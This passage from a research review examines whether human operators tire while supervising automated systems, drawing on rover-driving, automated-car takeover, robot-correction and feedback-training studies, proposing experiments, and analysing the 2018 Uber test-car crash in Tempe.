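If the workload gap is real, relying on NASA-TLX to spot tired operators could be misleading, because people rated their workload lower in the night session, when they were sleepier. Glaros and colleagues think that daytime distractions made the noon session feel harder. Both sessions' average scores were below 42, the typical score for driving a car, so five hours of driving the rover apparently didn't feel very demanding.

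Rover driving resembles the start of a robot training run more than the end. The resemblance is loose even at the start, because each correction of a robot arm lasts only seconds and an insertion leaves far less room for error than driving does. The three-hour advice also doesn't carry over to the quiet part of a run, since the performance of Kelley's soldiers had declined within 45 minutes, and by the second hour Hart's operators were looking away from the screen much of the time.

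A fairly simple experiment could show whether NASA's drivers slowed down because of the driving or the time of night. Some drivers would start at midnight and others at 3 a.m., after being awake equally long, and both groups would take the reaction test at 3 a.m. If the drivers who were just starting were as slow as those who had driven for three hours, the time of night would be the problem, and replacing one sleepy driver with another would help very little.

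## Takeover experiments in automated driving

Unlike the drone operators and NASA's rover drivers, drivers of automated cars sometimes have to take over from a machine within seconds, as a robot operator does. The car steers itself while a person watches, and the person must take control when the car meets something it can't handle. Researchers have timed this kind of takeover far more often than any other. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments, nearly all of them in driving simulators, with 4,556 participants.

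### With and without an alert

A partially automated car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and step in without waiting for a warning, which is similar to human-gated robot supervision. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may read or watch a film until the car sounds an alert, which is similar to robot-gated supervision.

Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, only 34 came from conditions without an alert. In experiments that tested both conditions, drivers took over 0.58 seconds sooner with an alert. Across all 520 averages, however, the mean was longer with an alert (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), probably because drivers without an alert were usually watching the road already, while many of those with one were busy with something else. Comparing takeover times for human-gated and robot-gated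 robots from different laboratories could mislead in the same way.

### Watching for hazards for 40 minutes

Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton have studied drivers who get no alert. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes, and watched for hazards that it couldn't detect. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. According to a press release, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), they detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end than at the start.

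The same researchers ran a follow-up in 2019 with 60 drivers, most of them young. The simulated car travelled at 60 miles an hour through fog and passed a stopped car every two or four seconds. About one in 19 of the stopped cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one that did. Each car was visible for a third of a second.

According to Rice University, where DeLucia worked, drivers spotted at best about 88 percent of the hazards even in the first ten minutes, and their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over the whole drive. Accuracy dropped between the first ten minutes and the second, then did not change significantly. This drop came earlier than in most of the experiments Teichner pooled.

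Drivers became less willing to judge a car dangerous and less able to tell dangerous cars from safe ones. Some of this reluctance may have come from the training, in which one car in ten was dangerous, because drivers then had to learn that hazards had become rarer.

Drivers also missed more hazards when cars came every two seconds, and when they couldn't predict which side of the road the next one would be on. The researchers took this as support for resource depletion, but a harder task makes even a fresh person miss more. Depletion should also make the decline steeper in the harder conditions, and the differences in decline were not significant. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference, though, because each condition had only 15 people. In the slower conditions, each person met just eight hazards in ten minutes, so one extra miss lowered their detection rate by 12.5 percentage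 points.

*Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (2024) compared the two kinds of driving. According to the summary in *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), hazard detections fell over 40 minutes in both conditions, but only drivers of the automated car became worse at distinguishing hazards and more prone to false alarms. Tiredness from sitting in a simulator is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

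False alarms stayed level in the 2018 experiment, fell in the 2019 experiment and rose under automation in the later comparison. We therefore can't tell from these three experiments whether a robot operator will make more unnecessary corrections as a session goes on.

Scanlon and colleagues used a similar task and got a very different result. Each of their 28 participants drove for an hour manually and an hour in automated mode, at night on a simulated road. The parked cars stayed in view for 3.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the 2019 experiment. Accuracy was about 99 percent in both modes, and response times did not change significantly overall during the hour. People seemed to respond slightly faster in automated mode than in manual mode for about the first 20 minutes, but the difference was not significant in any ten-minute period.

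The participants did get drowsy: their eyes were closed for more of the time in automated mode, and increasingly so as either drive went on. Apparently, visibly drowsy people can still catch nearly every hazard if it stays in view for a few seconds. Viewing time may not be the only reason for the difference from 2019, because hazards also made up a larger share of the parked cars this time. But the result supports the idea that lost attention matters less when a robot's failures develop slowly.

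### On real roads

In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue on public roads, both manually and with partial automation. Meanwhile, the drivers did a detection task, responding to a simple signal as quickly as possible. Over eight successive periods, their performance declined more under automation than in manual driving. They responded most slowly in the Volvo, which Biondi and colleagues attribute to the design of its displays and controls.

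This agrees with Greenlee's comparison, but drivers may respond slowly to such a signal either because they are losing alertness or because they are paying so much attention to the road that little is left for the signal. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation*, used a detection task in the same four models, with 48 people in each. Drivers responded more slowly and missed more signals under automation, and Strayer and colleagues concluded that the drivers were watching the road more closely.

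In the on-road study by Strayer and colleagues, alpha waves, a brain rhythm that tends to strengthen with mental fatigue, were slightly weaker when the car was driving itself, whereas in Scanlon's simulator they were stronger. Drivers on the road also reported more excitement and nervousness under automation. All these differences were small, explaining at most 2.7 percent of the variation in any measure, and Strayer and colleagues found no meaningful difference in workload or arousal between automated and manual driving.

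The on-road results may be compatible, because Strayer and colleagues compared the two modes overall, while Biondi and colleagues followed the change over time. A nervous driver could start more attentive under automation and then lose attention faster. Real danger and having a researcher in the car, as Strayer's participants did, probably both help keep people alert.

Drivers may also be more vigilant while the assistance is new to them. Strayer and colleagues describe research from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in which people who borrowed cars with driver assistance for a month stayed vigilant. People who owned such cars were more likely to do something else while the assistance was on. If the same is true of robot operators, a study of newcomers could underestimate how much attention experienced operators lose.

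### How long a takeover takes

The average takeover time in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this variation depends on how much time drivers have. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average when a collision was less than about eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds when there was no urgency. Drivers with time to spare often use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat.

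Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to estimate the effect of each condition separately. It uses the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply:

T = 2.15 × m₁ × m₂ × …

The 2.15 seconds is the estimated time for an urgent takeover in a conditionally automated car that sounds an alert. The driver is looking at a screen but not holding it, and there is no other traffic to consider. Each m multiplies that time to account for one change to this situation.

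| Change | Multiplier | Takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| Seat or wheel also vibrates | 0.84 | 1.80 |
| No visual side task | 0.91 | 1.95 |
| Other road users to consider | 1.20 | 2.58 |
| No sound in the alert | 1.24 | 2.66 |
| Device in the driver's hand | 1.26 | 2.71 |
| Medium urgency | 1.28 | 2.75 |
| Low urgency | 1.60 | 3.43 |

A driver holding a phone in a low-urgency situation would therefore take about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.60 = 4.3 seconds.

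The model has no multiplier for fatigue, because the original papers often didn't report how drowsy the drivers were or how long the car had been driving itself. The closest evidence comes from a few experiments in which drivers had their eyes closed before the takeover. These drivers took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers with no other task.

Practice also makes fatigue hard to measure. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. If researchers test the same person after 10 minutes and again after 50, practice could hide a considerable slowdown from fatigue. Robot operators take over many times in a session, so most of the improvement from practice should come early.

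Average takeover times also leave out drivers who never react. If nine out of ten drivers take over after two seconds and the tenth crashes without touching the controls, the reported average is still two seconds. In a robot study, an operator could miss more failures as a session goes on without any change in average takeover time, so researchers need to report missed corrections separately.

Takeover times recorded in real cars differ from those measured in simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers and calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds. They see this as a sign that simulator times may not apply directly to the road. But the drivers were most likely trained test drivers watching for trouble, so the difference may be due as much to the drivers as to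 the simulators.

### Long automated drives

Few driving experiments last as long as a robot training run. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) lists 20 studies of vigilance in automated cars, and the longest drive lasted an hour. Nearly half of the studies tested each driver with a single emergency, which keeps practice from affecting the results but can't show how one person's takeovers change over time.

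People can get sleepy within an hour of automated driving. Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity*, had people sit through a 50-minute automated drive with nothing else to do. Eighty percent showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. They were more fatigued than they were after manual driving or when they did a memory task in the automated car.

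Boredom can also make takeovers worse. In *Effects of Task-Induced Fatigue in Prolonged Conditional Automated Driving*, drivers did various side tasks and then had to take control after 50 minutes. Those with monotonous tasks performed worse. Everyone took over after the same length of time, so time on task alone can't explain the difference. This favours the underload theory, although side tasks can also differ in how much they take a driver's eyes off the road and hands off the wheel.

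Workload ratings are less consistent. McWilliams and Ward note that people often report a lower workload after automated driving than after manual driving. Scanlon's participants did too, with averages equivalent to about 35 and 41 on the usual 100-point scale. But the drivers in Greenlee's 2019 experiment gave ratings well above 50. They had a third of a second to judge whether a car was sticking out by 38 centimetres, so their workload may have been high because the hazards were hard to see. A robot operator could also find a quiet session restful or exhausting, depending on how subtle the robot's failures are.

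### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

A short takeover time can be a sign of a poor takeover. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which drivers under time pressure or high workload responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. They also cite a review of eleven studies in which drivers with more time took over later but did it better. In robot training, an operator who looks up late and sees a part about to fall might yank the arm away, which would count as a prompt takeover if the time were measured from the alert.

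More time helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that takeovers tend to go better when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, and worse when they have far too much. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should adjust its warning to the driver:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

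Suppose a robot gives its operator three seconds' warning, and a fresh operator takes two seconds to respond. That leaves one second to work out what is wrong. If the operator slows to 2.8 seconds after an hour, only 0.2 seconds remain. An adaptive system would extend the warning to 3.8 seconds to restore that one second, if the robot can predict its failures that far ahead.

Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed at least 10 percent of the way. They don't use the moment when the hands return to the wheel, because that movement is mostly a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations. A tired robot operator might grab the controller as quickly as usual but take longer to decide where to move the arm, so researchers should record both when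 the operator grabs the controller and when they make their first deliberate input.

Drivers supervising an automated car sometimes look straight at a hazard and fail to act. On a test track, Volvo employees supervised a very reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then swerved, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane about three seconds away. Of the 76 drivers whose car would not brake by itself, 21 hit the object while looking at it, although all had been told to supervise the car and intervene. They probably expected the car to avoid it. Each driver faced the hazard only once, after 30 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether they would have reacted better after five. Still, the crashes show that gaze tracking can't confirm that a robot operator is ready to step in.

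Steering also gets worse over time. During the manual hour in Scanlon's experiment, gusts of wind kept pushing the car sideways, and drivers' average distance from the centre of the lane increased from 53 to 62 centimetres. They still spotted nearly all the hazards. A robot operator's corrections could therefore become less precise even while takeovers stay prompt, although the effect may be smaller because the corrections are short.

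### From cars to robot arms

Drivers' takeover times don't apply well to robot supervision, because drivers have to find the wheel and pedals and check the traffic, while a robot operator usually has a hand near the controller. Some effects probably go in the same direction, though. Picking up a phone during a quiet stretch should slow an operator down, and a sound or vibration should work better as an alert than a light on the screen.

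Failures are also much more common in robot training than on the road. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of an advanced partially automated car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour. The sleepiness that Coyne and colleagues observed is therefore mainly relevant to the quiet end of a training run. Greenlee's simulator resembles robot training more than real driving in this respect, because its hazards appeared about once a minute.

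The biggest difference is in the cost of mistakes. A missed hazard on the road can kill someone, as in the 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle, while a robot that drops a part usually just needs a reset. Suppose a missed failure costs M and an unnecessary takeover costs U. If p is the probability that the machine will fail without help, stepping in is worthwhile when

p > U / (U + M)

A late takeover is weaker evidence of fatigue in a robot operator than in a driver, because robot operators have good reason to wait longer. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary takeover, a driver should step in when the chance of a crash reaches 0.1 percent. A robot operator should wait until the chance of dropping a part reaches 33 percent if a drop is twice as bad as an unnecessary correction.

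Remote driving falls between in-car driving and robot supervision. A remote driver watches the road through cameras and, like most robot operators, is in no personal danger, but a mistake can still injure someone. Comparing remote drivers with people in the car would help show how much personal danger helps people stay alert.

Researchers could also test the effect of viewing time on a robot by staging two kinds of failure throughout a 90-minute session. In one, a part would slip out of the gripper within half a second. In the other, it would tilt for three seconds before falling. If viewing time explains the difference between the Greenlee and Scanlon experiments, operators should miss more of the sudden slips as the session goes on but still catch nearly all the slow tilts.

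## Experiments in which people correct robots

Drivers of automated cars are only a stand-in for people who watch a robot learn and correct its mistakes. Robot-learning researchers often say that these people get tired too, usually to explain why a robot should need less of their help, but hardly any have measured their fatigue.

### Claims that supervisors tire

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose a way to share a few human supervisors among many robots. They argue that human-gated methods don't suit long periods of training, partly because people "are prone to fatigue". For this they cite Murphy and Rogers (1996), *Cooperative Assistance for Remote Robot Supervision*. This is an odd source for a claim about fatigue, because its abstract presents a system that helps a remote person get a mobile robot out of trouble. Rogers and Murphy's earlier paper, *Tele-Assistance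 for Semi-Autonomous Robots*, also presents a design, along with some scenarios in which things go wrong.

Hoque and colleagues' own experiments couldn't have revealed fatigue. In their simulations, 10 supervisors looked after 100 robots, but the supervisors were fully trained programs. Their physical test used two people and four robot arms, and each run lasted only 250 steps. They judge each method by its return on human effort, which in simplified form is

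return = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

where M is the number of supervisors and N the number of robots. An hour of help costs the same in this formula whether it is the supervisor's first hour or fifth. Hoque and colleagues also assume that supervisors always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly, and they list both assumptions as limitations.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, present AutoSERL, a program that replaces the human operator in HIL-SERL training. When the arm strays more than two centimetres from a recorded demonstration, the program steers it back to a later point in the recording. They write that human operators suffer from "cognitive fatigue, inconsistent response times, and high labor costs". They cite no source for this claim and measure neither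 fatigue nor response times.

They do report how many minutes of training each method needed before the robot succeeded 50 times out of 50.

| Task | Human operator | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB stick | 6 | 8 |
| Inserting a plug | 8 | 8 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |
| Hanging up a hanger | 48 | 33 |
| Hanging up correction tape | 60 | 25 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 70 | 35 |

A program doesn't tire, so if fatigue slows training, the program's advantage over a human operator should grow with the length of the run. The table fits this prediction, with the biggest gaps in the two longest human runs. But those runs were long because training went slowly, so they would show the biggest gaps even if the operator had stayed alert. The program also steps in by a fixed rule, which may be easier to learn from than a person's changing habits. A count of takeovers and missed corrections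 in each ten-minute period would have been much more informative.

Some training sessions are long enough for a study of operator fatigue. *Mulligan* (2026) describes three HIL-SERL sessions that took 12 operator hours in total and never produced a policy that succeeded more than 8 percent of the time. In one session, the gripper flipped open or shut at the start of 128 of the 228 takeovers because a software fault carried the gripper setting over from the previous takeover. A researcher looking for signs of fatigue could mistake these flips for carelessness by the operator.

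### Sixty people and a robot that doesn't learn

The best direct evidence comes from a Yale University study, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. Participants who thought the arm was going wrong took hold of it and pushed it toward the correct hole. When they let go, the arm carried on to the nearest hole.

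Half of the participants had a poor robot, which would have succeeded in 25 percent of its attempts if left alone, and the rest had a good one, which would have succeeded in 75 percent. The arm was heading for a hole of the wrong colour in half of the planned failures and would have missed the holes in the other half. The researchers also varied how easily people could guess the arm's target from its early movement, but this made no significant difference to how many failures participants caught.

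Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In reality, the arm followed preset paths and everyone was paid the full amount. This deception is useful for studying time on task because, unlike in real training, the robot was no better at the end than at the start.

Wang and colleagues found that people missed 11.3 percent of the poor robot's failures and 2.8 percent of the good robot's. People also unnecessarily corrected the good robot in 9.8 percent of the attempts in which it would have succeeded, compared with 2.0 percent for the poor robot. The researchers had predicted the opposite on both counts, because they expected people to trust the good robot too much and the poor one too little. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the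 benefit of the doubt.

However, the missed-correction figures don't fit the rest of the data. Each person with the poor robot saw 48 failures and 16 successes. If they missed 11.3 percent of the failures, they left an average of 5.4 failures uncorrected, along with 15.7 successes. About a quarter of the uncorrected attempts should then have been failures, but the paper reports 4.1 percent. The appendix also counts 1,411 corrected attempts with the poor robot, or 47 per person, while the published rates imply 43.

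The numbers fit much better if someone accidentally swapped the labels of the two robots in both measures. People would then have missed 2.8 percent of the poor robot's failures, or 1.3 failures per person. Those would make up 7.9 percent of the attempts they did not correct, close to the paper's 7.1 percent for the other robot, and the expected number of corrections would be 47. The numbers fit nearly as well if someone swapped the names of the two measures instead. Either swap would mean that people missed a larger share of the good robot's failures than of the poor robot's (11.3 versus 2.8 percent with the first swap, 7.1 versus 4.1 percent with the second). This would agree with the original prediction about trust, and with vigilance experiments in which people miss more signals when signals are rare. Until the researchers recheck the figures, it is safer not to rely on the difference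 between the robots.

The change over time doesn't depend on the labels. People missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095), which is the opposite of a vigilance decrement. The paper gives rates for all 64 attempts and for the last 32, so we can calculate the first-half rates by subtraction if failures were spread evenly. The table uses the paper's labels and shows percentages.

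| Error | First 32 attempts | Last 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections, poor robot | 14.4 | 8.2 |
| Missed corrections, good robot | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Unnecessary corrections, poor robot | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Unnecessary corrections, good robot | 10.6 | 9.1 |

People caught more failures while their unnecessary corrections barely changed, so they apparently got better at telling failures from successes rather than just stepping in more often.

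Practice is the obvious explanation for why participants improved, when people in laboratory experiments usually get worse. They supervised only two attempts in the tutorial, so they were still learning how the arm moved when the count began. If practice helps more than tiredness hurts, performance rises even though people are tiring.

The task also lacked much of what makes watching hard. Even the good robot would have failed one attempt in four, while Mackworth's pointer skipped about once in a hundred steps. People stood and pushed the arm around, and the money gave them a reason to care about the last attempt as much as the first.

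The session was also short. Corrections came about 14 seconds into an attempt on average, so 64 attempts probably took around half an hour. This only partly explains the lack of decline, because in the experiments that Teichner pooled, most of the decline had already happened by then. The Yale result is therefore decent evidence that beginners with a frequently failing robot don't get worse in the first half hour. We can infer little from it about the second hour of a training run, when failures are rare and the operator has seen the same insertion several hundred times.

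In the same study, people corrected the good robot about a second earlier than the poor one for two of the three kinds of arm movement. This could complicate work on takeover times. If the same operator also reacts sooner as a robot improves, takeovers could stay prompt during training even though the operator is slowing down. The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the analysis treats about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent.

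### Longer and repeated sessions

Bianchi Moyen, Krohn and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation*, also write that operators are prone to fatigue, but they collected data that could have shown it. Their 20 participants each spent about two hours in the laboratory. They had to steer a wheeled robot through a kitchen, open a drawer, fetch a bottle, drop it in the drawer, close the drawer and park the robot. Each person did this three times with a virtual-reality headset and three times with an ordinary screen, in random order.

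People did well throughout, averaging 9.4 out of 10, and Bianchi Moyen and colleagues found no notable learning or fatigue effect. Each repetition was about 32 seconds faster than the one before, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Neither posture nor answers to a one-question workload scale changed significantly with repetition.

The analysis was unlikely to find fatigue, though, because it numbers the runs from 1 to 3 and then starts again at 1 when the participant changes displays. "First" runs therefore combine people's first and fourth runs, and "third" runs combine their third and sixth, so the two groups are only two runs apart on average. Comparing the first three runs with the last three would be a better test, since the random order of the displays roughly balances their effect. Completion times would be the best measure for this comparison because the scores are so close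 to the maximum.

The posture readings do suggest a problem for longer sessions. Operators usually had the upper arm raised by 45 to 90 degrees, and their overall posture was rated a medium risk for muscle and joint trouble over prolonged use. The two-hour sessions, which included training, calibration and questionnaires, may have been too short for posture to affect the scores.

Researchers have suspected fatigue after even shorter work. In Capy, Kwok and colleagues' *From Canada to Japan* (2025), 24 people in Canada moved a bottle 40 centimetres, using a robot in the same room in one session and a robot in Japan in the other. The order varied between participants. Mental demand was about 15 percent higher in the second session (p = 0.037). Capy and colleagues suggest that people might get tired over longer periods and need breaks.

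That is a lot to infer from two sessions of about three minutes each in a half-hour visit. Capy and colleagues tested six workload scales for effects of session, robot and order, which makes 18 tests, and this was the only significant result. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 60 percent chance of at least one result below the usual threshold of p = 0.05:

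1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 0.60

The overall workload was low and stayed about the same.

*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tracked operators' emotional states more closely. Thirty people used two robot arms to do three tasks, three times each: putting blocks in a cup, test tubes in a rack and a block in a test tube. After each task, they watched recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt at moments the software had flagged. The labels included focused, happy, frustrated, stressed and fatigued.

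Liang and colleagues plotted the labels against the percentage of each trial completed instead of the time since the start of the visit, which took about 90 minutes. A trial with the test tubes lasted about two and a half minutes, so their curves show how people felt from one tube to the next. Bad moments clustered around the fiddly grasping and alignment steps. They also combined fatigue with frustration, stress and sadness into one "adverse" category, which made up 13.4 percent of the labels among people who had no automatic help.

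Mental workload among those people rose from 4.3 out of 10 on the first task to 7.4 on the second. The second task was harder, so the increase doesn't show that they were tiring. The recordings have time stamps, so the researchers could still plot the "fatigued" labels alone against the order of all nine trials.

Liang and colleagues also trained a program to recognise these states from the operator's face, pulse and arm movements, so that the robot could offer help at bad moments. Its labels matched the operator's only 26 percent of the time. It did better than the other programs they tried, but it is much too unreliable for tracking fatigue.

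### Feedback thins out as training goes on

People train some learning programs by rewarding or punishing what the programs do, usually by pressing a key, instead of taking control. Researchers have repeatedly found that people give less of this feedback as training goes on. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people trained a game-playing program. The number of times they gave feedback in every 200 steps rose early in training and then "decreased dramatically", whether or not they had been encouraged to compete.

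People may give less feedback over time because they are tired or because the learner already behaves well. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) mentions both explanations and describes an experiment that supports the second. Online participants saw examples that presented a virtual dog as bad, alright or good at a task, then trained it by rating each of its moves on a slider. They tended to rate the same move positively if the dog had been bad and negatively if it had been better. Feedback therefore depends on what the person expects of the learner. The experiment had only three short training rounds, so it can't show whether fatigue adds to this effect in a long session.

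Some researchers assume that people will stop giving feedback. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) points out that training may take so long that the person leaves before it ends. It models this with a probability *p* of feedback at every step until a stopping time, and no feedback afterwards. Older learning programs did worse when the feedback stopped, while the new one handled the loss. But the stopping time was set in the simulation, not measured in tired people, who would probably respond less and less often before stopping.

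The same question arises for takeovers, which usually become rarer during successful training. A model from Teegavarapu and colleagues could help to answer it. They assume that at each step the operator takes over with probability α if the robot has made too little progress over the last *k* steps, and with a lower probability β otherwise. If the robot is stalled for a share *s* of the time, the takeover rate is

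rate = αs + β(1 − s)

Suppose the operator takes over at 20 percent of steps when the robot is stalled (α = 0.20) and at 1 percent when it is not (β = 0.01). Early in training the robot is stalled 30 percent of the time, so the operator takes over at 6.7 percent of all steps. Later it is stalled only 5 percent of the time, and the rate falls to 2.0 percent even though the operator is as alert as before. If fatigue had also halved α, the rate would be 1.5 percent. Most of the decline comes from the robot's improvement, and the effect of fatigue is hard to see in the overall rate.

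Fatigue would be much easier to see in α itself. Teegavarapu and colleagues kept α constant, but they could estimate it separately for the early and late parts of each training run. They also had four people supervise 12 runs each to compare learning methods, so they could compare early runs with late ones. A fall in α wouldn't prove fatigue, because the operators may have come to trust the robot to get itself moving again, but a constant α would be good evidence against much fatigue, at least over runs of that length.

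### Experienced operators wait on purpose

Late takeovers are not always a bad sign. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems and could help it once in each by marking a place for it to go. They watched recordings, so everyone saw the robot do the same things until they stepped in. In each tunnel system, the robot eventually got stuck or made a poor choice.

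Novices stepped in earliest. More experienced operators waited until closer to the failure, and several said they did so deliberately. One let a stuck robot keep trying for 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes got unstuck by itself.

Waiting seems to have helped. The researchers ran the simulation forward from each intervention to see how much of the tunnels the robot would have explored. It explored more after help from intermediate and experienced operators than after help from novices, whose interventions were no better on average than leaving the robot alone. But experienced operators also chose better places to send the robot, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from waiting. In one tunnel system, the robot did better without human help.

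Only five of the 27 people were experienced, and the analysis treats each person's four interventions as independent, so the exact differences are uncertain. Experience also had a fairly small effect compared with everything else that affected intervention times, which had a standard deviation of about 107 seconds even within the same group and tunnel system. People supervising a robot arm have much less time to decide, but they may differ in the same way on a smaller scale.

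During a long session, beginners may start to take over later because they have learned which problems the robot can solve. An operator whose takeovers come half a second later in the second hour than in the first could therefore be tired or better at the job. To find out which, researchers have to check whether the later takeovers still prevent failures. Learning can also make takeovers earlier. One novice who thought they had waited too long in the first tunnel system stepped in at the next as soon as the robot was in continued difficulty.

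### What a direct test would need

None of these studies followed practised operators through hours of watching and correcting a robot while controlling how often it failed. Alternating every half hour between a robot that fails often and one that rarely fails would separate fatigue from boredom, but it would not isolate the effects of practice and deliberate waiting.

To limit the effect of practice, operators could supervise the same robot on several earlier days, until their rates of missed and unnecessary corrections stop changing. The main two-hour session would begin and end with a 20-minute test of 40 simulated attempts, 12 of which would fail without help. The researchers would prepare two sets of attempts and give half of the operators one set first and half the other. Between the tests, the operators would supervise either a busy robot or a quiet one.

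A second group of equally practised operators would take the final test rested. If they did better than the operators who had been working for 100 minutes, the failures couldn't explain the difference, because both groups would see the same ones.

By rewinding the simulator after each takeover, the researchers could check whether the correction was necessary. They could also start a standard correction later and later to find the last moment at which it still works. The operator's safety margin is then

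margin = latest useful takeover − actual takeover

Suppose an operator must take over within 1.5 seconds after a part starts to slip to save it. An experienced operator who always takes over after 1.2 seconds saves every part. A tired operator who takes over after 0.6 seconds half of the time and 1.8 seconds the other half has the same average takeover time but loses half of the parts.

Researchers should record how many times each operator takes over and how long each takeover lasts. *I3L* (2026), a robot-learning paper, calculates both for each round of training. It also tracks each operator's cumulative intervention share, which is less useful here because it changes slowly. If an operator controls 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the steps in four equally long rounds, the cumulative share after the last round is still 12.5 percent.

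Different causes should leave different patterns in the final test.

| Change since the first test | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Takeovers come later, with fewer unnecessary corrections and no more missed ones | The operator has learned to wait |
| Takeovers come later, with fewer unnecessary corrections but more missed ones | The operator has become too cautious, through fatigue or trust |
| Most takeovers are as prompt as before, but the operator misses some obvious failures | Lapses of attention |
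| Takeovers are prompt, but corrections take longer or fail more often | Tiredness from steering |

With 40 operators, each test would include 480 failures. If the share of missed corrections rose from 5 to 10 percent, the number missed would rise from 24 to 48, which should be enough to detect the change unless a few people account for most of the misses. Twelve failures in 20 minutes would also make a bored operator more alert, much as the telephone call did in Mackworth's experiment. The researchers should therefore look separately at the first failure of the final test, which operators with the quiet robot would see after it had worked almost perfectly for 80 minutes.

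## Evidence from operators at work

A direct test like that may be years away, but people already supervise and steer machines for whole shifts. Accident investigations, company policies, surveys and news reports describe their working conditions better than a laboratory study can, but they rarely record how well someone performed each hour.

### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat had much the same job as an operator in human-gated supervision. She was supposed to watch a machine that was still under development and take control if it was about to fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the trip from video,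 phone records and the car's data.

The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes and moving for 31.5 of them. While it moved, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. She last looked down six seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, looked up one second before the collision, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

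The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact. To stop completely, the operator would have had to brake hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, which is faster than the average urgent takeover in driving simulators. But slowing the car could have been enough to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with its own emergency braking on, which Uber's system had switched off. Braking began 1.4 seconds before the impact, and the pedestrian got clear in 17 of 20 variations. By that measure, the operator had about 2.5 seconds after the curve to notice the pedestrian and brake.

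The crash is poor evidence for a vigilance decrement. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, and the operator had been at the controls for only about 45 minutes, including time in Uber's garage. Her distraction also didn't build up during the drive. The show was already streaming when the car reached the public road, and her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came about 15 minutes later.

Instead, the NTSB blamed automation complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, typically because it seldom fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. Those trips probably did more to make her complacent than the 39 minutes before the crash. A robot operator starting a tenth session with a familiar, nearly trained policy could also be inattentive from the first minute, in which case performance would show no decline with time on task.

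About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the operator that its self-driving system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The car gave no warning about the pedestrian until 0.2 seconds before the impact. The software had classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited a second before reacting, as Uber had programmed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. So an operator who responded promptly to an alert missed a failure that she had to notice herself, as in human-gated supervision. Robot-gated supervision would help such an operator only if the robot could detect its own failures.

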